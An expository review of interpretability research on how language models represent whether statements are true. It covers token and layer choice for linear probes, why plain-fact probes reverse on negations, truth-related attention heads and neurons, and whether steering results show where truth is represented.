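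1. Fit a linear classifier that gives every token in the other bags a score of about −1 or lower. In a bag with a true statement, only the average score matters, and it should be at least (2 − n)/n, where n is the number of tokens. This is the average if one token scores +1 and the rest score −1. With eight tokens, it is −0.75.
2. Score all tokens from the true statements. Label the highest-scoring ones positive, provided they belong to the part that completes the claim ("Latvia" and the full stop in "The city of Riga is in Latvia."). Label all others negative.
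3. Train an ordinary linear classifier on these token labels.

A final step combines the three probes and lets the method abstain when a prediction is too uncertain. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested it on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of Matthews correlation coefficients across models, using the best layer for each. A coefficient of 1 means perfect classification, and 0 means no better than guessing.

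| Probe | Tokens scored | City locations | Medical indications | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL | Last | 0.98–1.00 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.83–0.93 |
| sAwMIL | All | 0.98–1.00 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.83–0.93 |
| Difference in means | Last | 0.60–0.80 | 0.48–0.60 | About 0.4 |
| Difference in means | All | 0.00–0.31 | 0.00–0.25 | 0.00–0.22 |

If sAwMIL has to label every statement instead of abstaining, its average scores are 0.96, 0.79 and 0.87.

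Much of the large gap between the two methods comes from the labels they were trained on rather than the tokens they use. The difference-in-means probe was trained only on "true" and "false", so it can label a statement "neither" only by abstaining. A last-token classifier trained on all three labels is a fairer comparison, and it does about as well as sAwMIL on the last token. When both score all tokens, sAwMIL does better in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. The last-token classifier's result is then the label with the highest score at any token, so an overconfident score on one word can make it wrong.

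The first two rows of the table also count against the objection itself, because sAwMIL does no worse when given only the last token. At least in these short statements, the signal reaches that token. The advantage of sAwMIL is that its user doesn't need to know where the statement ends.

The method also depends partly on the researchers to identify the informative tokens. In step 2, they specify which part of each training statement completes the claim, and every token before that part becomes a negative example. The finished probe ignores "the city of", as this training would lead us to expect.

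There is some evidence that training on all tokens gives a better direction. sAwMIL transfers better to other subjects than the three-label last-token classifier. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also shifted activations along each "true" direction just before the word that completes the claim, and compared how much the probabilities of the correct word and a random word changed. In units of the unexplained variation in these changes, the effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL, 0.33 for the last-token classifier and 0.16 for the difference in means. The 95% intervals for the first two overlap (0.36–0.52 and 0.27–0.40), so this experiment alone doesn't show which of those two methods is better.

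### The case for the final token

Researchers read only the final token partly for convenience and partly because the alternatives have drawbacks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares the final token with two ways of combining all the tokens. Averaging their vectors dilutes a signal present in only a few tokens. Taking the largest value of each vector entry across tokens preserves such a signal but is sensitive to outliers. In three classification tasks about companies' environmental, social and governance practices, the final token worked best for the environmental task and the largest values for the other two. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses a version of the largest-value approach to detect made-up content in model output, because it can combine different features from different tokens.

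In *Monkey Jump*, a classifier that learned how much weight to give each token did about as well as one that used only the final token. This is unsurprising, since the first classifier could learn to put all the weight on the final token.

For one common experimental design, averaging can't add anything at all. Some methods present the same claim twice, in versions that differ only at the last token, and subtract the activations. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out what happens if one averages over all L tokens first. The activations before the last token are identical in both versions, so they cancel:

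average(A) − average(B) = (last token of A − last token of B) / L

The paper confirmed this on 5,030 items from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, where the two sides pointed in almost exactly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99999).

Dividing by L when averaging over tokens is harmful because it shrinks the difference vector for longer texts, whether or not they are true. Using the final token alone instead of the average reduced the share of claims that a difference-in-means probe labelled true from 66% to 55%, and raised AUROC by 0.022. The argument about L is exact, but applies only when the two texts are identical up to their last token. A model's own reply may continue long after the answer, so the final token may be a poor place to look for truth.

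## Probing every layer with facts, negations and arithmetic

For short statements that end in a full stop, the full stop is a reasonable token to probe, but the layer must also be chosen. Many studies of truth directions use only one layer, so it is hard to tell whether their findings apply to the model as a whole or only to that layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer, using statements that take different amounts of work to check. The best layer depended on the kind of statement, and some probes that were almost perfect on plain facts ranked negated facts in exactly the wrong order.

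### Nine tasks and a probe at every layer

The nine sets of statements cover the locations of cities and simple arithmetic:

| Task | Example | Where a probe separates true from false |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle layers |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle layers |
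| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late layers |
| Counting for two countries | Of six listed cities, exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece. | Late layers |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | Late layers |
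| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | Late layers, less clearly |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. | Late layers, less clearly |

The false equations miss the correct result by at most 10, so a rough sense of magnitude isn't enough to spot them. Poulis and colleagues tested four models trained to follow instructions: Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers), Llama-3.1-8B (32), Gemma-2-2b (26) and Gemma-2-9b (42). Most of their reported results, and all of their figures below, are for Llama-3.1-8B. In the basic setup, the model receives the statement with no instruction, and the probe reads the residual stream at the final full stop.

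The full stop also provides a useful control, because a probe applied to its embedding can only perform at chance. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested statements that ended in the answer word instead. Across six models, the AUROC at the embeddings then averaged 0.534 rather than 0.500, before the models had processed anything. The small excess came from the identity of the answer words.

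Probes detect the truth of equations at later layers than the truth of plain facts, probably because the model has to calculate the result before it can compare it with the stated one. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier research that places this calculation in the middle to late layers. At layer 12, their probe for one-operation equations had an AUROC of about 0.65, while the probe for plain facts had been nearly perfect since layer 4.

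Counting over two cities is only an apparent exception, because a model can check that statement without counting: "exactly 2" of two cities means both of them. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list to three cities, the AUROC dropped from about 1.0 to about 0.8, and lists of four and five made little further difference. The need to count therefore seems to matter more than the length of the list.

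The experiment didn't test whether the models can answer these questions, so another possible explanation for the weak probes is that the models can't. If a model gets the count wrong, there may be no clear signal of the right answer in any layer. Vicidomini recommends testing a model's behaviour before studying its activations, because noise from a task the model can't do is easy to mistake for a complicated representation. The harder statements are also longer, and the experiment doesn't separate length from difficulty.

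Even where some signal exists, it may lie along a different direction. At layer 25, a probe trained on the two-city task had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city task, while a probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82. The probe's direction also accounted for little of the variance in some tasks, about 1% for five-city counting and for one-operation equations, compared with 17% for plain facts. However, the probe trained on one-operation equations transferred well to the first three factual tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.96, so a direction that accounts for little of the variance in one task can still work on others.

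### Why a probe for plain facts reverses on negations

The first two rows of the table show that, from layer 4 onwards, the probe trained on plain facts classifies new plain facts almost perfectly. In layers 4 to 10, however, its AUROC on negated facts is close to 0, which means it almost always scores false negated statements higher than true ones. For example, it scores the false statement "Toronto is not in Canada" higher than the true statement "Chicago is not in Canada". In the middle layers, a probe trained only on plain facts also works on negated ones.

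Researchers already knew that such probes have trouble with "not". Levinstein and Herrmann had found it in an early truth classifier, and Marks and Tegmark had found that training on both plain and negated statements fixes it. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation. They approximate the activation for a statement as

h = μ + t · G + t · p · P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is the polarity, +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. G is a general truth direction, which always points from false to true. P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true for plain statements and the opposite way for negated ones.

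For the city statements, this is the earlier formula for truth and association, with an average added and P replacing the association direction.

The formula gives the exact condition for a reversal. As in the earlier formula, the difference in means is 2(G + P) for plain statements and 2(G − P) for negated ones. If we score negated statements along G + P, the direction learned from plain ones, the gap between the average true and the average false statement is

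2(G + P) · (G − P) = 2(|G|² − |P|²)

The cross terms cancel, so the angle between G and P doesn't matter. The probe works on negations if G is longer than P and reverses if P is longer.

To see this in numbers, suppose activations have only two entries and the averages μ are zero. In an early layer, let G = (1, 0) and P = (0, 2). In a later layer, let G = (2, 0) and P = (0, 1). The plain-fact probe is then (1, 2) in the early layer and (2, 1) in the later one, and the scores are:

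| Statement | Early activation | Early score | Later activation | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto is in Canada (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Chicago is in Canada (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | (−2, −1) | −5 |
| Chicago is not in Canada (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Toronto is not in Canada (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−2, 1) | −3 |

The two probes are equally good on plain statements, so a researcher couldn't tell from those scores that the early one fails on negated statements. On negated statements, the early probe has an AUROC of 0 and the later probe has an AUROC of 1. In a layer where G and P had the same length, both negated statements would score 0, and the AUROC would be 0.5. A non-zero μ would shift the scores of all negated statements by the same amount, which can make a fixed cutoff inaccurate but doesn't affect AUROC.

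Poulis and colleagues measured how strong the two directions are at each layer. To isolate the variance related to truth, they followed Bürger and colleagues in centring the activations for each dataset and averaging those for true and false statements separately. They then measured the fraction of the variance among these averages that lies along each direction. At layer 7, P accounts for about 0.38 of this variance and G for about 0.1. Since variance grows with the square of length, P is roughly twice as long as G, much as in the invented early layer. At layer 12, each accounts for about 0.33. By layer 16, G accounts for more than P, and P's share is falling.

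The formula therefore predicts a reversal in early layers, then chance performance, then recovery. Poulis and colleagues found broadly this pattern. The condition is exact only for a difference-in-means probe. They used logistic regression, which also accounts for variation within each group, so the turning point could be a few layers earlier or later.

The early-layer probes were trained only on statements without "not", so they can't have learned to detect that word. They must have learned something like whether the city and country match, and the model can't represent that without having retrieved where the city is. The early layers mostly lack the step that combines the match with "not". Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mostly capture surface features such as polarity and that the model has not yet computed truth at that stage, which understates what the early layers do.

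The general direction is present to some extent even in early layers. In the example above, the first entry alone classifies all four statements correctly in the early layer, but training a probe only on plain statements doesn't favour that entry. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* notes that a general direction may exist even when a probe fails to generalise, because training may have failed to find it.

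### Does truth have two directions at every layer?

Bürger and colleagues estimated G and P from plain and negated statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary. At layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, the two largest components explained over 60% of the truth-related variance. Adding statements with "and" or "or" revealed no third component of similar importance. They found the same structure at one layer each in LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma-7B.

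They also built a classifier from G and a separate direction that detects negation. The classifier was 94% accurate on topics left out of the training set. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture did equally well, so most of the benefit on new topics comes from including negated statements in the training data. The classifier did better than logistic regression on statements with "and" or "or", at 75% compared with 70%.

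Some statements have no component along P. True and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate along G but not along P. More than two directions also carry some information about truth. City statements remained separable after Bürger and colleagues removed both G and P, which suggests that the model has features that track truth only within one topic. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Truth is Universal*, G might itself be a combination of other features, and it still works when the statement ends in another token, such as an exclamation mark.

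According to Poulis and colleagues, layer 12 happens to lie in the middle of a transition, so the equal importance of G and P there is not a universal property of how models represent truth. Their measurements support this for Llama-3.1-8B. The measurements are also consistent with the formula, which fits all the stages if the lengths of G and P can change with depth.

The transition occurs at different depths in different models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini derived a direction from plain statements at layer 14 of 28. It had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain facts but 0.079 on negated ones. A direction derived from both kinds of statement reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The directions for plain and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415, which implies that P had about 2.4 times the variance of G if the two are perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-8B, G already dominates halfway through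 the model, the same relative depth.

One possible reason is that Vicidomini used a version of Qwen without assistant training, while Poulis and colleagues used only models with it. Laubrock found a similar contrast between models before and after such training. But the Llama and Qwen models also differ in size and training data, so we can't identify the cause from this comparison.

### What changes when the prompt asks for a verdict

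In all these experiments, the model merely processes a statement. Poulis and colleagues also tried a prompt made up of the question "Is the following correct?", the statement and "Answer:". They read the activations at the final colon.

This changed the truth directions considerably. For plain facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones. For counting and arithmetic, the two sets became more similar in the last layers. But different wordings of the question produced similar directions.

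Probes trained on bare statements also did worse on the new prompts. The drop was sharp at some layers for plain and negated facts, and large throughout for counting. Probes for arithmetic were more robust.

Transfer from arithmetic to facts improved when Poulis and colleagues included a question in both the training and test prompts. On the first three factual tasks, the average AUROC of the probe trained on one-operation equations rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the probe for two operations, which had transferred poorly, reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in transfer from the counting tasks. Transfer to the harder counting tasks remained poor in every model.

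Several controls help to explain the change:

- Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference, so the punctuation mark isn't responsible.
- Removing "Answer:", so that the prompt ended with the statement, left the directions close to those for bare statements. The question alone therefore has little effect on what a probe reads at the statement's full stop.
- Replacing the question with "Green table running bright." but keeping "Answer:" also changed the directions, though less than a real question did, and it didn't improve transfer.

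The large change thus occurs only when the prompt asks a question and the probe reads a position where the model is about to answer it. The probe at the colon is plausibly picking up the verdict the model is about to give, as in the patching experiment at the final colon in LLaMA-2. This would also explain the better transfer, since "correct" is the same verdict for a city and for an equation. But it would make the result less relevant to how the model represents truth when the prompt doesn't ask for a verdict.

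### How depth compares across studies

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made the first comparison of layers for detecting truth, before most of the work on truth directions. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, they trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from the activations at the last token. They tested five of the 32 layers in each of OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7B, always on a topic that the classifier had not seen in training. They also tested OPT's classifiers on 245 sentences that OPT had generated.

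| Layer | OPT, statements by others | LLaMA-2, statements by others | OPT, its own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65% | 83% | 56% |
| 20 | 71% | 81% | 60% |
| 24 | 69% | 76% | 61% |
| 28 | 65% | 73% | 64% |
| 32 | 64% | 71% | 62% |

For LLaMA-2, the best layer was the earliest one Azaria and Mitchell tried, so an even earlier layer could be better. For OPT, the best layer moved from 20 to 28 when they tested on sentences OPT had generated, and they had no explanation for the shift. They report that layer 28's advantage is statistically significant, but the test seems to compare repeated training runs on the same 245 sentences, so it gives little evidence about whether the ranking would hold for other sentences.

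More recent results also suggest that the middle of the network is best for simple facts. Vicidomini used a large set of factual statements to find the best layer for a single truth direction in each of 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters. The best layer was between 0.36 and 0.63 of the way through the network, a range too wide for any fixed rule about which layer to use.

The signal gets weaker after the peak. In Llama-3.2-1B, the AUROC of a freshly fitted direction fell from 0.69 to 0.55 over the next three layers. When Vicidomini set the output of the MLPs in those layers to zero, the AUROC was 0.74. Doing this also raised the AUROC in the other eight models tested. This suggests that late MLPs partly overwrite or rearrange the signal, perhaps because the last layers mainly prepare the next token. The decline in LLaMA-2 from layer 16 onwards is consistent with this.

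*How Context Shapes Truth* compares directions instead of accuracies. It asks four models to write text supporting or refuting a claim, with or without a relevant passage in the prompt. For each claim, subtracting the activations for the false completion from those for the true one gives a truth vector just before the model starts to write. The angle between the vectors with and without the passage goes through three phases:

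1. In early layers, the vectors are nearly perpendicular.
2. The angle then drops sharply. In Llama-3.1-8B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the drop starts around layer 9 and ends near layer 15. In the smaller Qwen and SmolLM models, it starts at layers 14 to 16 and ends between layers 20 and 25.
3. In later layers, the angle mostly stays flat. In three of the four models, it grows again when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training.

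Truth probes are also often most accurate in the middle layers of these models. The angle is harder to interpret because, for any one claim, the true and false completions differ in whether the prompt asked for support or refutation, and this difference is the same with and without the passage. The vectors could therefore converge because the model represents the instruction consistently, even if its representation of truth changes.

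Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, located the best layers by changing the model's answers. Their prompts told the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to a factual statement. At each layer and each of the last five tokens, they trained a direction so that adding it would turn "No" into "Yes" for false statements and removing it would turn "Yes" into "No" for true ones. The training objective also penalised changes in the model's responses to unrelated requests.

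They then measured how often removing the direction turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, this rate rose steeply at 60–75% of the model's depth and fell in the very last layers. The final token gave the strongest effects. With the best directions, 98.6% to 100% of answers switched.

These layers are later than most of the peaks for probes on plain facts, but the two results are compatible because the training objective rewards any direction that controls the answer, whether it represents truth or an intention to answer "Yes". The model also prepares its answer at the final token of such a prompt. When Yu and colleagues didn't restrict the output, some models answered "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions don't just promote one English word. They could still represent either agreement or truth.

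Yu and colleagues also found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that could switch nearly all answers in the larger models. Only one direction in each set was at all similar to the difference in means, and only slightly, with a cosine of about 0.12 to 0.23 in Gemma-2-9b. Many directions can evidently change a model's answer, so the layer where it is easiest to change isn't necessarily the layer where truth is easiest to read.

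### Ways to choose a layer

Researchers who want a single layer usually choose it in one of three ways. Marks and Tegmark used patching. Azaria and Mitchell compared the accuracy of classifiers at different layers. Bürger and colleagues looked for the layer with the highest ratio of variance between true and false statements to variance within each group. Poulis and colleagues write this ratio as

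R = (‖μ(true) − μ‖² + ‖μ(false) − μ‖²) / (Var(true) + Var(false))

where μ is the overall average. A high value means that the two groups are far apart compared with their spread. Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 for Llama-3-8B, layer 14 for LLaMA-2-13B and layer 16 for Gemma-7B on this basis. For LLaMA-2-13B, the result is almost the same as Marks and Tegmark's layer 15, although one team used the chat version of the model and the other the base version.

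The methods can disagree because the variance ratio counts all variation within a group, including variation that a probe can ignore. Suppose that activations have two entries and only the first is related to truth. At both layers A and B, the first entry averages +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Within each group, the first entry has a standard deviation of 0.1 at layer A and the second has one of 5, while both have a standard deviation of 1 at layer B. The ratio is higher at layer B (0.5) than at layer A (0.04), but a probe would do better at A. It would be nearly perfect there because it can ignore the second entry, while at B its AUROC would be only about 0.92 if the values follow a normal distribution.

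The ratio also doesn't distinguish a general truth direction from a polarity-sensitive one. If G and P are perpendicular, the squared distance between the true and false averages is proportional to |G|² + |P|² for both plain and negated statements. A layer can therefore have a high ratio because P is long, which is when a probe trained on plain facts reverses on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues found that the ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, so even this method doesn't identify a single layer for each model.

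Validation accuracy can mislead in a similar way if the validation set contains only plain statements. Poulis and colleagues' plain-fact probe is nearly perfect on plain statements from layer 4, which leaves little basis for choosing between layer 7, where it fails completely on negations, and layer 20. Vicidomini chose layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B using plain statements, and the resulting direction reversed on negated ones. Adding negations to the validation set would have exposed the problem. Patching doesn't depend on a probe, but the layer it identifies may differ for other prompts.

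Choosing the best of many layers also makes a probe look better than it is. Vicidomini estimated this bias on a set of 45 pairs of statements by randomly swapping the labels "true" and "false" within pairs, then repeating the search over 29 sets of activations, including the embeddings. Over 200 repetitions, the best AUROC averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of runs. The real labels gave 0.938, so that signal was not an artefact of the search. But an AUROC of 0.6 from a similar search on so few statements would not be evidence of a truth direction.

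## Attention heads that separate true from false

The probes in the previous section read the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many layers. A probe on a single attention head reads only the information that head has gathered from the text so far. Heads that separate true statements from false ones are candidates for the parts of a model that compute a truth value or pass it on. But truth may also be readable in heads that barely influence the answer, so probe accuracy alone doesn't show that a head has either role.

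### What a probe on one head reads

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. Each head's weighted average of value vectors is a vector *o* with 128 entries. A matrix W, different for each head, turns it into a vector with 4,096 entries, the width of the residual stream:

new vector = old vector + W₁o₁ + W₂o₂ + … + W₃₂o₃₂

The layer's MLP then adds its own output. The probe usually reads *o* before the multiplication by W, so it doesn't show what W and the later layers do with a difference between true and false statements. They might amplify it or remove it.

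### Shifting the heads with the most accurate probes

Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and colleagues probed heads in this way in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Each question has several true and several false answers. For each question-answer pair, they recorded every head's output at the last token, then trained a separate probe for each head to predict whether the answer was true.

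Many heads separated true from false statements no better than chance, but others, mainly in the early and middle layers, did much better. The best was head 18 in layer 14, with an accuracy of 83.3% on held-out examples. A classifier that combined all the heads reached only 84.4%, so this one head already contained most of the information the larger classifier could use.

The method, known as ITI, then shifts the 48 most accurate heads while the model writes its answers. For each of these heads, θ is the difference in means between true and false answers, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ. At every token the model generates, ITI replaces *o* with

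o + α · σ · θ, where α = 15

The shift is the same whether the model would otherwise have given a true or a false answer. It is also 15 standard deviations, which pushes the outputs of these heads far outside their normal range.

A model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer, so the main score multiplies the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, ITI raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. Shifts along random directions had almost no effect. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, found a much smaller gain in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. ITI raised truthfulness from 56.4% to 57.6% and informativeness from 25.6% to 27.8%.

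### True heads and False heads in Vicuna

*Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's output instead of from probes. It studies how Vicuna-33B, which has 60 layers with 52 heads each, answers questions about short descriptions. One prompt describes Sarah as slow, Donna as rational and Steven as selfless, then asks whether Steven is altruistic. The answer depends on the descriptions in the prompt, so the model can't just recall it.

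Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is expensive in a model of this size. Ni and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the result from gradients:

estimated effect ≈ (activation in the other run − activation in this run) · gradient of the output

Their version averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Working backwards from the "Yes" or "No", they found the following route:

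1. In layers 14 and 15, a few heads write a true or false signal at the last word of the claim ("altruistic").
2. An MLP in layer 15 processes the signal at the same position.
3. A later head copies it to the end of the prompt.
4. An MLP in layer 36 turns it into a preference for "Yes" or "No".

Ni and colleagues call heads 18 and 46 in layer 14 True heads because they respond to true claims. The False heads are head 0 in layer 14 and head 51 in layer 15. All four heads are about a quarter of the way through the model. Swapping activations at the end of a statement changed LLaMA-2-13B's answer at a similar depth, 20% to 35% of the way through, although the tasks are different.

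The heads compare two pieces of information. By layer 14, other heads have brought Steven's description, "selfless", to the position of "Steven" in the question, and the premise that fits "altruistic" to the position of that word. If the two premises match, the True heads at "altruistic" attend strongly to "Steven". If the claim fits Sarah or Donna instead, the False heads do. Ni and colleagues measure a head's activation by its largest attention weight on any token except the first, which heads in these models attend to by default. In a sample of 96 questions, these values separated true claims from false ones well.

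To test whether the model uses these heads, the experimenters changed the attention weights. When the right answer was "Yes", they strengthened the True heads and disabled the False heads, and they did the opposite when it was "No". Accuracy on three tasks rose by 17 points in Vicuna-7B, 14 in Vicuna-13B and 6 in Vicuna-33B, each with its own True and False heads. The method can't be used to improve a model, because the experimenter has to know the answer to choose which heads to strengthen.

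Ni and colleagues also ran the intervention in reverse on 330 questions that Vicuna-33B had answered correctly. Strengthening the wrong set and disabling the right one flipped 131 answers, which lowered accuracy to 60%. These heads matter, but most answers stayed correct, so the model must have other ways to reach them. The researchers don't report the same intervention on randomly chosen heads.

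The four heads also carry information about ordinary facts. A small classifier that received only their four attention values was 84% accurate on Marks and Tegmark's city statements and 97% accurate on the Spanish translations. Vicuna-33B itself scored 90% and 98% when asked directly.

Ni and colleagues left negated statements out of their test on ordinary facts, but their other results suggest that these heads represent only whether two things belong together, not whether a statement is true. In some tasks, the model sees a solved example and then completes a sentence of the same form, such as "So Mary doesn't have a kind of". The solved example is true because the person and the thing don't belong together. When Ni and colleagues traced these tasks, the heads that mattered at the solved example were the False heads, whereas in the affirmative versions they were the True heads. A detector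 of matches would behave the same way. Probes trained only on plain statements have the same ambiguity.

### Fetching stated truth values

The Vicuna questions give the model a complete claim to check, whereas *A Implies B* (2024) traces a task in which the model must first find the relevant truth values. A typical prompt gives two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", states that A and D are true and B is false, and ends with the question of whether C is true. After several solved examples, the model should write a short proof that starts with "A is true". The analysis covers only the proof's first token, "A". To choose it correctly, the model must find the rule for C and then the fact that satisfies it.

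Changing the variable in the question changes both the relevant rule and the correct first token. Patching between the original and changed prompts identified 13 important heads in Gemma-2-9B, which fall into four groups that act in sequence at depths of roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

A second test kept the 13 heads as they were and fixed all other heads at their values from the altered prompt. The score is the logit difference between the two candidate first tokens, divided by the model's normal difference. The score was 0.94 with all 13 heads intact and −1.0 with none, so without them the model preferred the answer to the altered question as strongly as it normally prefers the original answer. The last column of the table gives the score when one group was missing.

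| Group | Example | Where it attends | Score without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | Layer 19, head 11 | From the variable in the question to the conclusion of the relevant rule | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving | Layer 23, head 6 | From the final colon to the variable in the question | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing | Layer 26, head 12 | From the final colon to the sentence with the relevant fact | 0.17 |
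| Decision | Layer 30, head 9 | From the final colon to the variable that should start the proof | −1.11 |

Every group of heads is necessary for the effect. The result differs from the experiments in which a model gathers a clause's meaning at its full stop. Here most of the computation starts only after the model has read the question, and the fact-processing heads attend to the stated facts from the end of the prompt. Working out the consequences of "A is true" may serve little purpose before the model has read whether the question is about C.

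Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B have the same four groups of heads, with some differences. In the 27B model, several fact-processing heads influence the output directly rather than through the decision heads. It also has heads that attend to "and" and "or" in the rules. Its prompts included rules with "and", while those for the two smaller models used only "or", so model size may not be the only reason it differs.

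Researchers were not looking for representations of truth when they found these heads. A decision head selects which fact the model cites, so a probe trained to separate true from false statements might well miss it.

### Heads inherited from a base model

Choi and colleagues tested whether truth stays readable in the same heads after a model is trained further. They gave models a passage, a question and an answer that was either supported by the passage or made up. For each head, they trained a probe on the head's output at the last token of the answer and called the probe's accuracy the head's Truth Score. They then compared models with their descendants, including Vicuna-7B with two LLaVA models that extend it to process images.

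Within a model family, the correlation between the heads' scores was 0.77 to 0.98. When the base model and its descendants were scored on different datasets, the correlation between Vicuna and the LLaVA models was still 0.51 to 0.64. Between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B, it was only 0.04 to 0.08. The descendants' scores probably stayed similar to the base model's because further training had barely changed the weights of the attention heads.

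Mistral may still have such heads despite the near-zero correlation. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so nothing in training would make head 5 of one model correspond to head 5 of another.

Choi and colleagues also report that 16 of the 20 highest-scoring heads in LLaVA-1.5 (80%) are in layers 10 to 31, and they take this as a sign that truthful heads are in the middle and deeper layers. However, those layers make up 69% of the model, so about 14 of the 20 heads would be there by chance.

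They then multiplied each head's output by a factor based on its Truth Score, so that high-scoring heads had more influence. On a benchmark where the model judges whether an answer is made up, this left Vicuna-7B's accuracy at about 39%, which is worse than guessing. The share of positive cases it caught rose from 9% to 25%, so the change mostly affected how often the model gave each verdict. Using scores from its base model, LLaMA-2-7B, raised accuracy to 48%.

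Scaling attention heads by factors based on their Truth Scores raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy at detecting whether an object is in a picture from 87.7% to 88.3%, while random factors lowered it to 87.1%. This control is too harsh to be very informative, because the random factors ranged from 0 to 2, while those based on Truth Scores ranged only from 1 to 1.3. Shuffling the Truth Scores among the heads would have been a fairer comparison.

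### Units smaller than heads

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, searched for individual neurons, which they defined as entries in the activations of MLPs and attention modules. They gave six models TruthfulQA questions with two options, A and B, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. For each neuron, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much it raised the probability of the correct letter and subtracted the same estimate for the wrong letter. They selected neurons with a large difference on at least 40% of the questions, then used a statistical test on a separate half of the data to remove those whose effect could be noise.

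They set the selected neurons to zero and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of random neurons:

| Model | Neurons selected | Normal accuracy | Random neurons zeroed | Selected neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7% | 65.9% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 49.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8% | 51.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 43.3% |
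| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.1% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9% | 61.9% | 49.4% |

The effect of 37 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B is striking. Most of the selected neurons are in the middle layers, with a smaller concentration in later ones. But it is doubtful that they represent truth. The search included only questions that the model answered correctly, so a neuron that helps the model output the letter of its preferred option would also have been selected.

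Zeroing the neurons also lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 tests on two other benchmarks, TriviaQA and MMLU. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that the neurons encode truth in general. But these tests were multiple-choice too. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on TruthfulQA but from 50.8% to 28.1% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The MMLU drop looks more like damage to the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions than to a general encoding of truth. A better control than random neurons would be neurons that matter for answering multiple-choice questions unrelated to factual truth.

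### Does the model use the heads that probes select?

ITI assumes that the heads with the most accurate probes are good places to intervene. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this on Alpaca-7B. They applied ITI's shift to the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, then to each of 16 random sets of 16 heads. Shifting the selected heads gave clearly better answers, while shifting the random ones often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

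However, ITI calculates each shift from the same activations that the probe uses. For a head with a poor probe, θ is mostly noise, so shifting that head would fail even if another change to it would work. Wang and Veitch therefore optimized an edit for each set of heads by training a vector, added to the heads' outputs, to make true answers more likely relative to false ones. Editing random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and both worked about as well as editing all the heads. They then tried 24 heads one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

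The single-head result is a little less surprising than it sounds, because the learned vector goes into one head but its strength depends on the outputs of all the heads in that layer. The edit can therefore use information from the other 31. Successfully steering a model from some location is still weak evidence of what that location normally does, because every head writes to the same residual stream and an optimised edit can work through almost any of them. The selected heads did keep a slight advantage when the test compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so they may differ somewhat from the others.

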